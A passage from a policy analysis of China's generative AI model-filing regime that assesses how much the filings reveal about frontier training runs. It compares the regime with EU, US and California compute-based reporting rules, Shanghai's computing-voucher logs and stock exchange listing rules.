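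The model list is most useful to outsiders for narrowing down who might be building frontier models, because any company that lawfully offers its own model to the Chinese public should be on it. A researcher can start from the 1,245 filings and exclude the adaptations. If Beijing's ratio held nationally, about 570 independently developed models would remain. That estimate is probably too high, because Beijing has more than its share of serious laboratories. The researcher would then need some measure of size to separate a university's engineering assistant from a frontier model, which the list doesn't include. Officials can narrow the field further with the data totals in the confidential files, if those totals are accurate.

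## Comparing filings with the models that labs are known to have trained

The public lists don't give models' sizes, so they can't show how much large-scale training they miss. A researcher can get some idea by checking which of the models that outsiders know about from technical reports, downloads and company records have filings.

### What outsiders know from other sources

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gave the model's size and the amount of training text. The research firm Exovera (2025) used both figures in a profile of DeepSeek that also reproduces the company's business registration. The registration shows that a partnership in Ningbo had put up 9.9 million yuan for 99% of the company, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, 0.1 million yuan for the rest. The total is about $1.4 million, a quarter of what V3's training cost at the price DeepSeek assumed. A business register can help a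 researcher find out who owns a developer, but registered capital doesn't indicate the size of the developer's models.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and test it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing start-up Z.ai (also called Zhipu). It also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American and Chinese models. A foreign government could therefore learn what a leading Chinese model can do without seeing its filing.

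Stock market listings are now another source, because companies that sell shares have to tell investors what they spend. Z.ai completed its listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, the first by a major Chinese AI developer, and MiniMax has also listed there. But a yearly total for computing doesn't show how much was spent on each training run, and it may include the cost of serving users.

All of these sources over-represent companies that want attention. A model its developer never announced is missing from both the outside record and the filings, so comparing the two gives only a minimum count of the models the filings leave out.

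### How many known models have filings

Bit Wise reports that in May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45% of them, or roughly 137, had completed filing. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. If none of those 60 had completed filing, the rate among the rest was about 56%. Some of the rest that had not completed filing were probably waiting for approval, since the CAC's total reached 190 that August.

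According to newer figures from the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Chinese developers had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models (China Daily, *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models*, 2025). The CAC had accepted 439 model filings by 30 June (MLex, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator*, 2025).

| Count | Chinese models | Model filings at about that time | Filings per 100 models |
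|---|---|---|---|
| 36Kr, May 2024 | 305 | About 137 | 45 |
| World AI Conference, July 2025 | 1,509 | 439 | 29 |

The two rates were calculated differently, so the lower rate in 2025 doesn't mean that more developers were evading the rules. 36Kr estimated how many of its 305 models had been filed, while the 2025 rate is one total divided by another. Those totals probably count different things. If the conference figure includes each released version, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 separately, although a single filing covers both.

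This difference could explain most of the shortfall. Qian names ten models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI released in 2025 and finds only three entries for them: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. That is a rate of 30 per 100, even though all three developers had filed. The close match with the national rate is a coincidence, but the rate could easily be similar in a country where every developer complied.

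The filings also include many models that don't appear in counts of notable releases. *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) counted 16 new Chinese models in September 2026. The CAC accepted 133 model filings in September and October of that year, about four times as many per month. Most of these were probably models adapted for a particular industry or product, which few people outside that market would notice.

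The number of filings can rise while the number of serious developers falls. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin found dramatically fewer models at the July 2026 conference than the more than 100 exhibited a year earlier. Over roughly the same year, the CAC's total number of filings more than doubled, from 439 to 988.

Comparing filings with the number of AI companies is even less useful, because a company that sells applications can use someone else's model. China Daily (2026) reported an official estimate of more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, and applications accounted for 55% of the industry the year before.

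The filings look much more complete when the comparison is limited to leading developers. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. All but StepFun appear in a table that Trivium China compiled in April 2025. The other eight had at least three records each and 187 in total, many of them algorithm filings for individual products.

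The two counts were made too far apart in time to calculate a proper rate. Still, they suggest that nearly every leading developer has filed with the regulator, but that the lists include only a small share of the models those developers have trained.

### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

The release dates of DeepSeek's models are well known, but the date of its model filing is less clear. Xinhua named DeepSeek among the services on file at the end of March 2025 but didn't say when the filing was accepted.

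| Date | DeepSeek's release | Public filing record |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | – | First algorithm filing appears |
| December 2024 | V3 | No separate entry |
| January 2025 | R1 | No separate entry |
| March 2025 | – | On the model list by the end of the month |
| Later in 2025 | V3.1 and V3.2 | No separate entry |
| April 2026 | V4 preview | No separate entry |

V4 came in a Pro version and a cheaper Flash version (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). DeepSeek was also among the companies that released new models that September. If DeepSeek had not updated its confidential file since the CAC accepted it, the file was more than a year old when V4 appeared.

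Even a first filing follows the main training run, and Qian estimates that entries typically appear about three months late. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after V3, while Qian's shortest estimate for reviewing a newly developed model is two months. This suggests that later versions don't wait for a new review. DeepSeek could have submitted R1 before it released V3, but there is no sign that it did.

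Refiling seems to have been rare even when regulators expected it. According to Qian, the older algorithm filing system was meant to track model updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek's second algorithm filing may cover a different product rather than an update.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models changed even more under a single name. The first two, K1 and K1.5, were closed models that customers used through an API, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models. After DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot began publishing its models' parameters, including K2's. It released K3 shortly before the July 2026 conference, and the programmer Willison (2026) was testing K3.1 Pro by 23 October. The model list doesn't show that Kimi went from a closed model to one that anyone can download, although this greatly changes what other people can do with it.

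Alibaba's Qwen entry covers models with different purposes. The 2025 models that Qian names include one for programming and one for images. A single version can also involve more than one kind of hardware. Triolo reports that Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a reader of the list could not learn this from a filing under the model's general name.

The CAC probably knows about most of these updates. DeepSeek announced V4 publicly, and any official can try it. Bit Wise also found signs that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with older online platforms. That evidence dates from 2024 and doesn't show what they discuss. If the contact resembles the supervision of social media, it mainly concerns content. Officials may then know how V4 answers sensitive questions but have no figures for its training data or chips.

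Chinese regulators probably know more than the public about safety tests. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models, including nine with results published at or before launch. The CAC receives results for each model that goes through a filing, but not necessarily for later versions.

### Models that stay inside the developer

Under the research exemption, a developer doesn't have to file a model that only its own staff use. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a legal guide by 李 and 徐 of the law firm Guantao, advises that purely internal deployment of models such as DeepSeek's needs neither filing nor registration for now. Its readers are mostly companies that install somebody else's model, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's own.

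Labs routinely do small training runs without filing them. Interconnects describes both DeepSeek and Moonshot as focusing on one main line of models and running small experiments that eventually contribute to it. None of these experiments needs a filing. Large internal models are much harder to document because outsiders usually learn of a model when the company releases it.

The CAC learns nothing about internal models from filings, but other officials can ask about them. In the weeks before July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the participants. The state planning agency also attended. Officials evidently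 knew that unreleased models existed or soon would. The report relies on anonymous sources, none of whom described officials asking how the companies had trained the models.

Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partially state-owned, so the state may also learn about the company's internal work through its stake. How much it learns would depend on the size of the stake and the rights that come with it, which Graylin does not specify.

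China has engineers who could properly examine an unreleased model. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a system for testing models on hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo considers it perhaps the most technically capable institution in the country for this work. But he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

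### Failed and delayed runs

A training run that fails produces no service, so the developer has nothing to file. Developers have little reason to publicise these failures, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company abandoned a model or renamed and rescheduled it.

The best recent evidence concerns delays. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, November 2026) reported that American restrictions were holding up flagship models at Z.ai and DeepSeek. New rules limited Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made it harder to train other models on their chatbots' answers. *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to 2027. Moonshot estimated that the time between its major releases could double.

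These reports don't show that any company gave up on a run. A delayed model may be half trained, waiting for chips or in need of another attempt. An official who relied on filings couldn't tell these cases apart and would have no reason to notice the delay, because a new version of Kimi or GLM wouldn't normally create an entry. The official could instead ask the company or read the same news reports.

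### Open weights and services abroad

An open-weight model can spread widely without its developer running a service. Guangzhou's guide describes model filing as a procedure for putting a generative AI service online. A developer that only uploads the model's parameters to a download site could therefore argue that it provides no service and doesn't need to file, though a company that then runs the model for the Chinese public would need to file.

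Open weights are too common in China for this to be a minor exception. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how these models quickly became central as Chinese laboratories rushed to develop their own systems after ChatGPT. But it is hard to name a leading laboratory that publishes weights without also offering a service. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all have public products, so they need filings anyway.

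Chinese legal experts also seem to see a gap in the rules. In May 2026, experts at a roundtable on open-source AI proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court that Reuters cites. They would have had less reason to propose this if the existing procedure clearly covered the release of weights.

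Officials can download open-weight models like anyone else, read the parameter count and architecture directly from the files, and test the models without the company's filter. The files don't include the training data or a record of the chips used for training, so officials would still have to rely on a technical report or ask the developer for that information.

A company that launches abroad first, as Apple did with Apple Intelligence, also avoids the filing as long as it keeps the product away from the mainland public. Some Chinese start-ups have gone further and moved abroad. According to the Reuters report, the authorities investigated Manus and several others in 2026 to see whether they had broken export control laws. The planning agency also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus. Manus is known for an AI agent, not for large training runs, so its departure probably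 hid little training from the CAC. But the case shows that other parts of the state can investigate a company that has left the CAC's reach.

The province on the public list does not show where a model was trained. Graylin reports that frontier training in China still relies largely on advanced Nvidia chips that companies use through partners abroad. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia.

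### Business customers, universities and the military

The records that Qian studied include services for several business customers but not those for a single one, although officials don't always apply this distinction in the same way. When 01.AI shifted towards business customers in early 2025, it did little new training and mainly used DeepSeek's models to build tools for them.

Alibaba keeps the parameters of some models private, but any model that it offers to the public through an app or an API still needs a filing. The main gap in the filings is models that a company trains for one customer and runs on that customer's own machines. If the customer is a ministry or a state-owned company, part of the state knows about the model even if the CAC doesn't.

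Universities and research institutes accounted for a fifth of 36Kr's models. Institutions that offer a model to the public do file, as Tongji University did with CivilGPT. Others only adapt an existing model for campus use. Zhejiang University, for example, built an assistant on DeepSeek-V3. Most of these institutions are public, so education and science officials could ask about their larger projects, and a university with a form like Peking University's would already have some of the answers. Few universities are likely to have enough chips for a frontier training run in any case.

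Military research is also outside the filing system. The public doesn't know its scale, and the CAC may know little about it. But the armed forces answer to the same Party leadership as the CAC, so the state would know about a large military training run even if the regulator did not.

### Whether Chinese laboratories hold models back

Competition narrows some of these gaps by giving Chinese laboratories strong reasons to release a good model soon after they finish it. Graylin found that text chatbots earn little in China and that foreign demand is driving the laboratories' growth, so an unreleased model earns them nothing abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed K3 by about three months. A laboratory that is short of chips also can't easily spare them for a large model it doesn't intend to sell.

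American restrictions may strengthen this pressure by leaving Chinese models further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. A lab that is catching up has less to gain from keeping its best model secret. But longer intervals between releases give a company more time to train before outsiders see the result.

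Officials learn from fast releases mainly through public announcements and the models themselves. Fast releases may even make the confidential files less useful, because each new release leaves the original description further out of date.

In July 2026 the American company Anthropic offered Mythos, a powerful model designed for cybersecurity professionals, only to selected American organisations. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argued that China already has a way to control the release of such a model. If that control is the filing requirement, it would work for a public chatbot, but a developer that supplied its model to a few security companies under contract might not need to file.

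There is no clear public case from 2026 of a Chinese laboratory deliberately withholding a finished frontier model. The Ministry of Commerce's talks covered unreleased models, but every active developer has some between releases. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. Graylin suggests that the leaders may not yet have known about the plans, that officials may disagree among themselves, or that the restrictions under discussion may be narrower than a general move to closed models.

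Analysts disagree about how regulation will change. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports warnings that it could change soon as models such as GLM-5.2 catch up with the frontier. Kristy Loke, who wrote part of Graylin and colleagues' report, sees little incentive for a blanket ban and expects a mixture of risk tiers, testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

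The experts at the May 2026 roundtable proposed keeping the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. A model that the Chinese public could use would still need a filing, but one barred from release would not, because its developer would have no public service to file. The filings would then leave out the models that worried officials most, unless the new rules included a separate duty to report them.

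## Rules and records that describe training more directly

China requires a filing when a generative AI service is offered to the public. The European Union, the United States and California have based requirements on the size of a training run, which lets a government ask about a model before it becomes a product. The closest Chinese equivalents are the paperwork for a computing subsidy in Shanghai and a stock exchange's listing rules.

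### Reports triggered by compute

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) passes 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with this much compute carries systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. According to a recital, developers can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate compute in advance. The Commission can therefore learn of a large run while it is still under way.

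The notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold, but the developer must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The documentation covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training compute and time, the energy used, and the origin and amount of the data. An official could use these records to check the reported compute against the size of the model and its dataset. The public gets a summary of the training data.

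The Act is weaker on models that stay inside a laboratory. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A recital also excludes models used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for other people and don't affect anyone's rights. The Act does cover foreign developers, even if they publish their weights. A Chinese laboratory that offered a model above the threshold in Europe would have to give Brussels a compute figure, whether or not the CAC had asked for one.

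President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to following training as it happened. It applied even to companies that only intended to develop a model above its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) lists what these companies had to report: current and planned training, the security of the training process, who owned the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of relevant red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total capacity. The cut-off was 10²⁰ operations per second, about fifty times the theoretical maximum of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

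There was little opportunity to test the order. According to McKernon and colleagues, no existing model met its main threshold in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. It applies once a developer begins training such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using frontier models internally. SB 53 thus covers models that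 are never released to the public, but a developer can comply without reporting its chips, data or exact compute.

Illinois passed a related law in July 2026. It adds a yearly independent audit of large developers, according to the Merits & Tree digest.

### A registry designed for frontier models

McKernon and colleagues proposed that national governments keep registries of frontier models. A developer would register a model before deployment and report:

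- its number of parameters and a general description of its architecture;
- the compute used in training, retraining and post-training;
- the amount, type and provenance of the training data;
- general information about the hardware;
- its security measures and test results.

The developer would confirm or update the registry entry twice a year. Governments would fine noncompliant companies a percentage of their turnover, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. This customer check resembles the base-model clause removed from China's safety standard in 2024. The twice-yearly updates would address another problem with China's filings, which can still describe a model after its developer has replaced it.

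McKernon and colleagues see little value in the Chinese registry as a source of information about frontier models. They say it collects basic data, such as the provider's name and field of application, plus a self-assessment, and that its main purpose is to manage AI's effect on public opinion. This is a fair account of the 2022 algorithm register, but it leaves out the model filing track, which by 2024 involved a long security report and test accounts. Their complaint still holds that existing registries give governments too little insight into compute and capabilities, because nothing published shows that the CAC asks for training compute.

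Their proposal would also leave gaps. It requires registration before deployment, so a government could still learn of a training run months after it ended, and a model that was never deployed would not appear in the registry. They also advise against combining the registry with a licence, because safety tests were too immature in 2024 to decide which models to allow. China's filing, by contrast, works as a licence and collects little about how the developer trained the model.

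| Instrument | Trigger | Timing | Training compute | Training data | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model filing | Public service with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability | Before launch | No known field | Sources and amount | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will | Yes | Public summary; details on request | Mostly exempt |
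| US order (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Ongoing, including planned runs | Training activities and cluster capacity | No | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning | At release; about every three months for internal use | No figure required | No | Risk summaries from large developers |
| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | Above the most capable models of 2024 | Before deployment, then twice a year | Yes | Amount, type and provenance | Not covered |

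Beijing might not learn much by copying a foreign compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model each took less than half of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and less than a twentieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, may have exceeded the EU threshold. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Merits & Tree digest. If it uses about 3% of them for each token, as K2 did, training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both the 3% and the 20 trillion are guesses, but they suggest that the EU threshold is now near the upper end of the compute used to train Chinese models. A Chinese rule set at 10²⁶ might cover very few models.

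### Shanghai's log of computing jobs

Officials ask the most detailed questions about training in any public Chinese form to check whether a company used the chips it rented. In April 2026 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission invited companies to apply for "computing vouchers", which subsidise rented computing power for developing or applying large models and agents (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Each applicant fills in a log with one line for every computing job.

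The commission's template contains invented entries to show how this works. The imaginary company has rented 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days. Its first job, MOE-Step-1, ran on 72 Nvidia A800 chips from 2 a.m. on 1 January 2025 to 11 p.m. on 20 February. That is 50 days and 21 hours, or 3,663 chip-days. The other 56 chips were used for a second model for much of that time. The five jobs in the log add up to 10,190 chip-days, so the company used 88% of the capacity it had rented.

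An official could estimate compute from the first line. The A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, as DeepSeek's did, 3,663 chip-days would amount to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of the compute for V3.

The log also gives the model's size and the number of tokens, which allow a second estimate. The template lists the model as "8*7B" and the data as five billion tokens. The notation usually means a model with eight parts, only some of which work on any one token. Mistral's Mixtral, a well-known model of this type, uses about 13 billion parameters at a time. With that number, the usual formula gives

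6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

about 85 times less than the estimate from the chips. At the assumed speed, the 72 chips would have finished in less than 15 hours, not 51 days.

The entry is only an example, so the mismatch is harmless, but in a real application it would be a good reason to ask questions. The company might have trained on the same data dozens of times, left its chips idle for weeks, or run something else. An official who saw only the token count or only the number of chips would not have noticed anything odd.

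The commission also verifies the log, and no account of the CAC's review describes a similar check. Applicants bring the original computer logs to the review meeting, along with software for searching them, so that reviewers can look up any job on the spot. Start and end times must match to the second. An accounting firm separately audits the spending against contracts, bank receipts and the computing supplier's statements. The audit template has a column for the type of chip, with Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B as sample entries. The United States has restricted exports of both Nvidia chips to China since 2022. The template doesn't show that anyone rented them, but whoever wrote it evidently thought that applicants might have done so.

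A second voucher subsidises the purchase of training data. Its audit lists each dataset with its seller, contract number, date and price. An official could compare this list with the purchased data the company declared in its model filing, and might find a dataset the company had left out.

All this covers only companies that operate in Shanghai and apply for the subsidy. The computing must come from an unaffiliated supplier, so a company that trains in its own data centre or its parent's cannot claim. Applications arrive in four batches a year, after the jobs have run. The subsidised jobs may also be small. The quarter of computing shown in the template comes to less than a tenth of the chip-days that V3 took, on slower chips.

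District officials review each application before it goes to the commission. The notice does not mention the CAC or provide for sharing the logs with any other regulator. One part of the Shanghai government could therefore hold a complete record of a training job while the CAC's Shanghai office reviewed the same company's filing without it.

### A stock exchange's listing rules

The Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) has a guideline for large-model companies that want to list on its STAR Market before they have much revenue. A company has to show that it leads its field technically, and should discuss evidence such as the scale and complexity of its models, their capabilities, robustness and safety, their rankings in major tests over the past year, and its ability to obtain and manage data.

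The answers go into the prospectus, so anyone can read them, and the banks and other firms that handle the listing must check that they are true. Investors can also sue over a false prospectus, which gives a company a stronger reason to be accurate than the modest penalties for a false filing do. But the guideline doesn't define "scale", so a company could give a parameter count without the number of tokens, the chips used or the length of the training run. Applicants will also tend to describe their best model and say little about the rest, because the information is meant to prove that the company is ahead.

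Applicants must describe the progress of their research in the prospectus and warn investors that it may fail. A careful applicant might therefore mention a model that it delayed or abandoned, which generative AI filings never reveal. However, a general warning would probably meet the requirement.

The guideline covers only applicants that use this route. DeepSeek and ByteDance have not sold shares to the public, and Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong. The CAC can read a public prospectus, but the guideline does not make it a recipient of the application. Information moves mainly from the CAC to the exchange. An applicant must already have a large model in wide use and must have completed any filing the law requires, so the exchange relies on the CAC's decision without giving the CAC new information.

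### What the CAC could add

The CAC could ask for more information without a new statute because it controls the application form. Shanghai's log shows that companies can report chip types, chip counts and times for each job. If the CAC asked companies for chip-hours and active parameters along with a token count, officials could estimate and cross-check the compute of every filed model. They could also use the unfiltered test accounts to look for dangerous abilities, with the technical support that Article 19 already lets inspectors demand.

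Regulators also tend to build on existing rules and records, as when they extended the algorithm register to chatbots. They did so again in July 2026, when new rules took effect for chatbots that imitate human companions. Within a few months the CAC had listed a companion chatbot among its filings. The new duties, however, concern users' emotional dependence, their privacy and the protection of children, not how models are trained. In their July digest, lawyers at Merits & Tree see regulation extending from models and algorithms towards particular uses, which is a move away from training.

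There is some political demand for more attention to frontier risks. According to Singer and Sheehan, Xi Jinping has warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks from AI, and sixteen Chinese companies made safety commitments similar to those of foreign developers around the time of DeepSeek-R1's release. The CAC has also taken an interest in at least one dangerous use. According to the digest, it praised MiniMax in its report on its 2026 campaign for detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with the company's models. That case involved users of a finished product, but testers could put similar requests to a model before release.

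The police have begun to use the filings as a starting point for their own checks. In 2026 the cyber bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect models and services that were already on file. Its findings appeared that December in National Business Daily's *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau found that most operators still focused on making the model say fewer wrong things, and could not demonstrate control over how people use its output or where data goes. "Filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety," it wrote. It wants companies to keep records that let an inspector trace every data source, and it warned that a written policy is worthless in an inspection unless the company can prove it followed the policy.

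That is the strongest sign so far that Chinese officials want verifiable records, not just declarations. Police have also looked at training data directly. Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) describes a supplier of AI training data that police penalised in 2025 for processing facial and other biometric information without the required privacy assessment. But the inspections and this case concerned data protection and security, not the size of a training run or the abilities of the resulting model.

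### What stands in the way

A more detailed filing form would still come too late to influence a training run, and its compute figures would go out of date with the next version of the model. To learn about a run beforehand, the CAC would need a separate rule requiring developers to report training plans, which would mean narrowing the research exemption in the Interim Measures.

Changing that would be legally harder than changing a form. The lawyer Zeng Lin pointed out to Procuratorial Daily that the Interim Measures are only departmental rules, which rank below laws and the regulations of China's cabinet, the State Council. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, departmental rules cannot create a new licence. Chinese regulators have worked around this for chatbots by treating a filing as a permit. Using the same approach to stop a company from training a model in private would be a bolder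 step.

Officials are also under pressure to ask companies for less. After 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, gained influence over AI policy and the CAC lost some. Singer and Sheehan report that the NDRC promoted assessments of how new rules would affect the economy and business confidence. According to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026), in November 2026 an NDRC official promised transition periods and guidance to reduce the compliance burden, as well as "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies can try things out under looser rules.

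The argument from cost is weaker than it looks, because a rule for large training runs would affect few companies. *China's AI Policies*, a working draft by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts the organisations that had published the weights of an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. Fifteen were Chinese and four were American. Including developers that keep their large models closed, the total is probably a few dozen at most. The CAC could ask all of them to report chip-hours without changing the other thousand or so filings. Most of the burden that companies complain about comes from the test questions, keyword lists and data records that every applicant has to prepare.

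Chinese laboratories may have a better reason to object. Some train on restricted Nvidia chips through partners abroad, and if a form recording the supplier and location leaked, American enforcers could use it as a list of targets. The government might prefer to have no such list, or to keep it with an agency more secretive than an internet regulator. Officials already supervise some laboratories closely. Singer and Sheehan write that authorities in Zhejiang have reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and that some of its staff have handed in their passports. With that much access to a company, the government can ask about its chips without a form.

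A lack of expertise would mainly make it harder for the CAC to use the answers. An official needs little expertise to multiply chips by hours, but it takes specialists to design a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. The CAC could borrow specialists from a body such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. Lack of interest may be the bigger obstacle, since the safety standard's drafters dropped their clause on such dangers in 2024.

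The CAC could therefore easily require a form that covers compute, and the lack of one reflects its priorities more than the limits of its powers. A rule that covered unreleased models would need a different legal basis, which several pieces of legislation could have provided in 2026.

### What the 2026 legal plans cover

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not require companies to report how they use training data or computing power, though regulators could cite its wording on risk monitoring to support later rules.

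In July the CAC published a second draft revision of the main regulation on internet services, *互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026). As a State Council regulation, it would rank above the Interim Measures and could create a licence. But Article 2 limits it to internet information services in China and their supervision, so a model with no service attached would remain outside it. The draft would still require a security assessment only for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability, according to CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026).

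Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, published a draft ordinance on its AI industry the same month. Daily Business News's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (每日商报, 2026) reports that the draft would introduce graded safety assessments for open-source releases, which might apply to developers that publish weights without running a service. The rest of the draft would mostly help companies, by arranging more computing power for them and allowing somewhat wider use of copyrighted material in training.

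China still has no national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November. Scholars have written several proposals for one, including a draft that a Zhejiang University group published in October 2026. It responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. The questions it addresses include whether a developer may train on an illustrator's work without permission and who is liable for a chatbot's mistakes, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026). Like most of the Chinese legal debate, the draft treats training as a question of whose data the developer used.

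An older proposal went much further. In August 2023 a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law under which the government would keep a "negative list" of risky AI, and companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on it. The list could have included frontier models before release. The text had no official status, but it shows that Chinese legal scholars have considered regulating development itself.

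The government has not said which approach it prefers. The NDRC promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on an AI law, as ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (IT之家, 2026) reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the agency's high-technology department, promised a comprehensive law, further legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin. Developers and operators would also have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, Phoenix reported.

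"Whole life cycle" should include training, and a law on computing power could naturally include a reporting threshold. But "whole life cycle" could mean only what the existing safety standard already covers, from data collection to a model's answers, with no compute figure required. The law could likewise be about building more computing power, which has been the main aim of Chinese policy in this area. The duty to disclose incidents might cover more of what happens inside laboratories than either, if it applied to incidents during model testing. The NDRC has not published a draft that would settle this.
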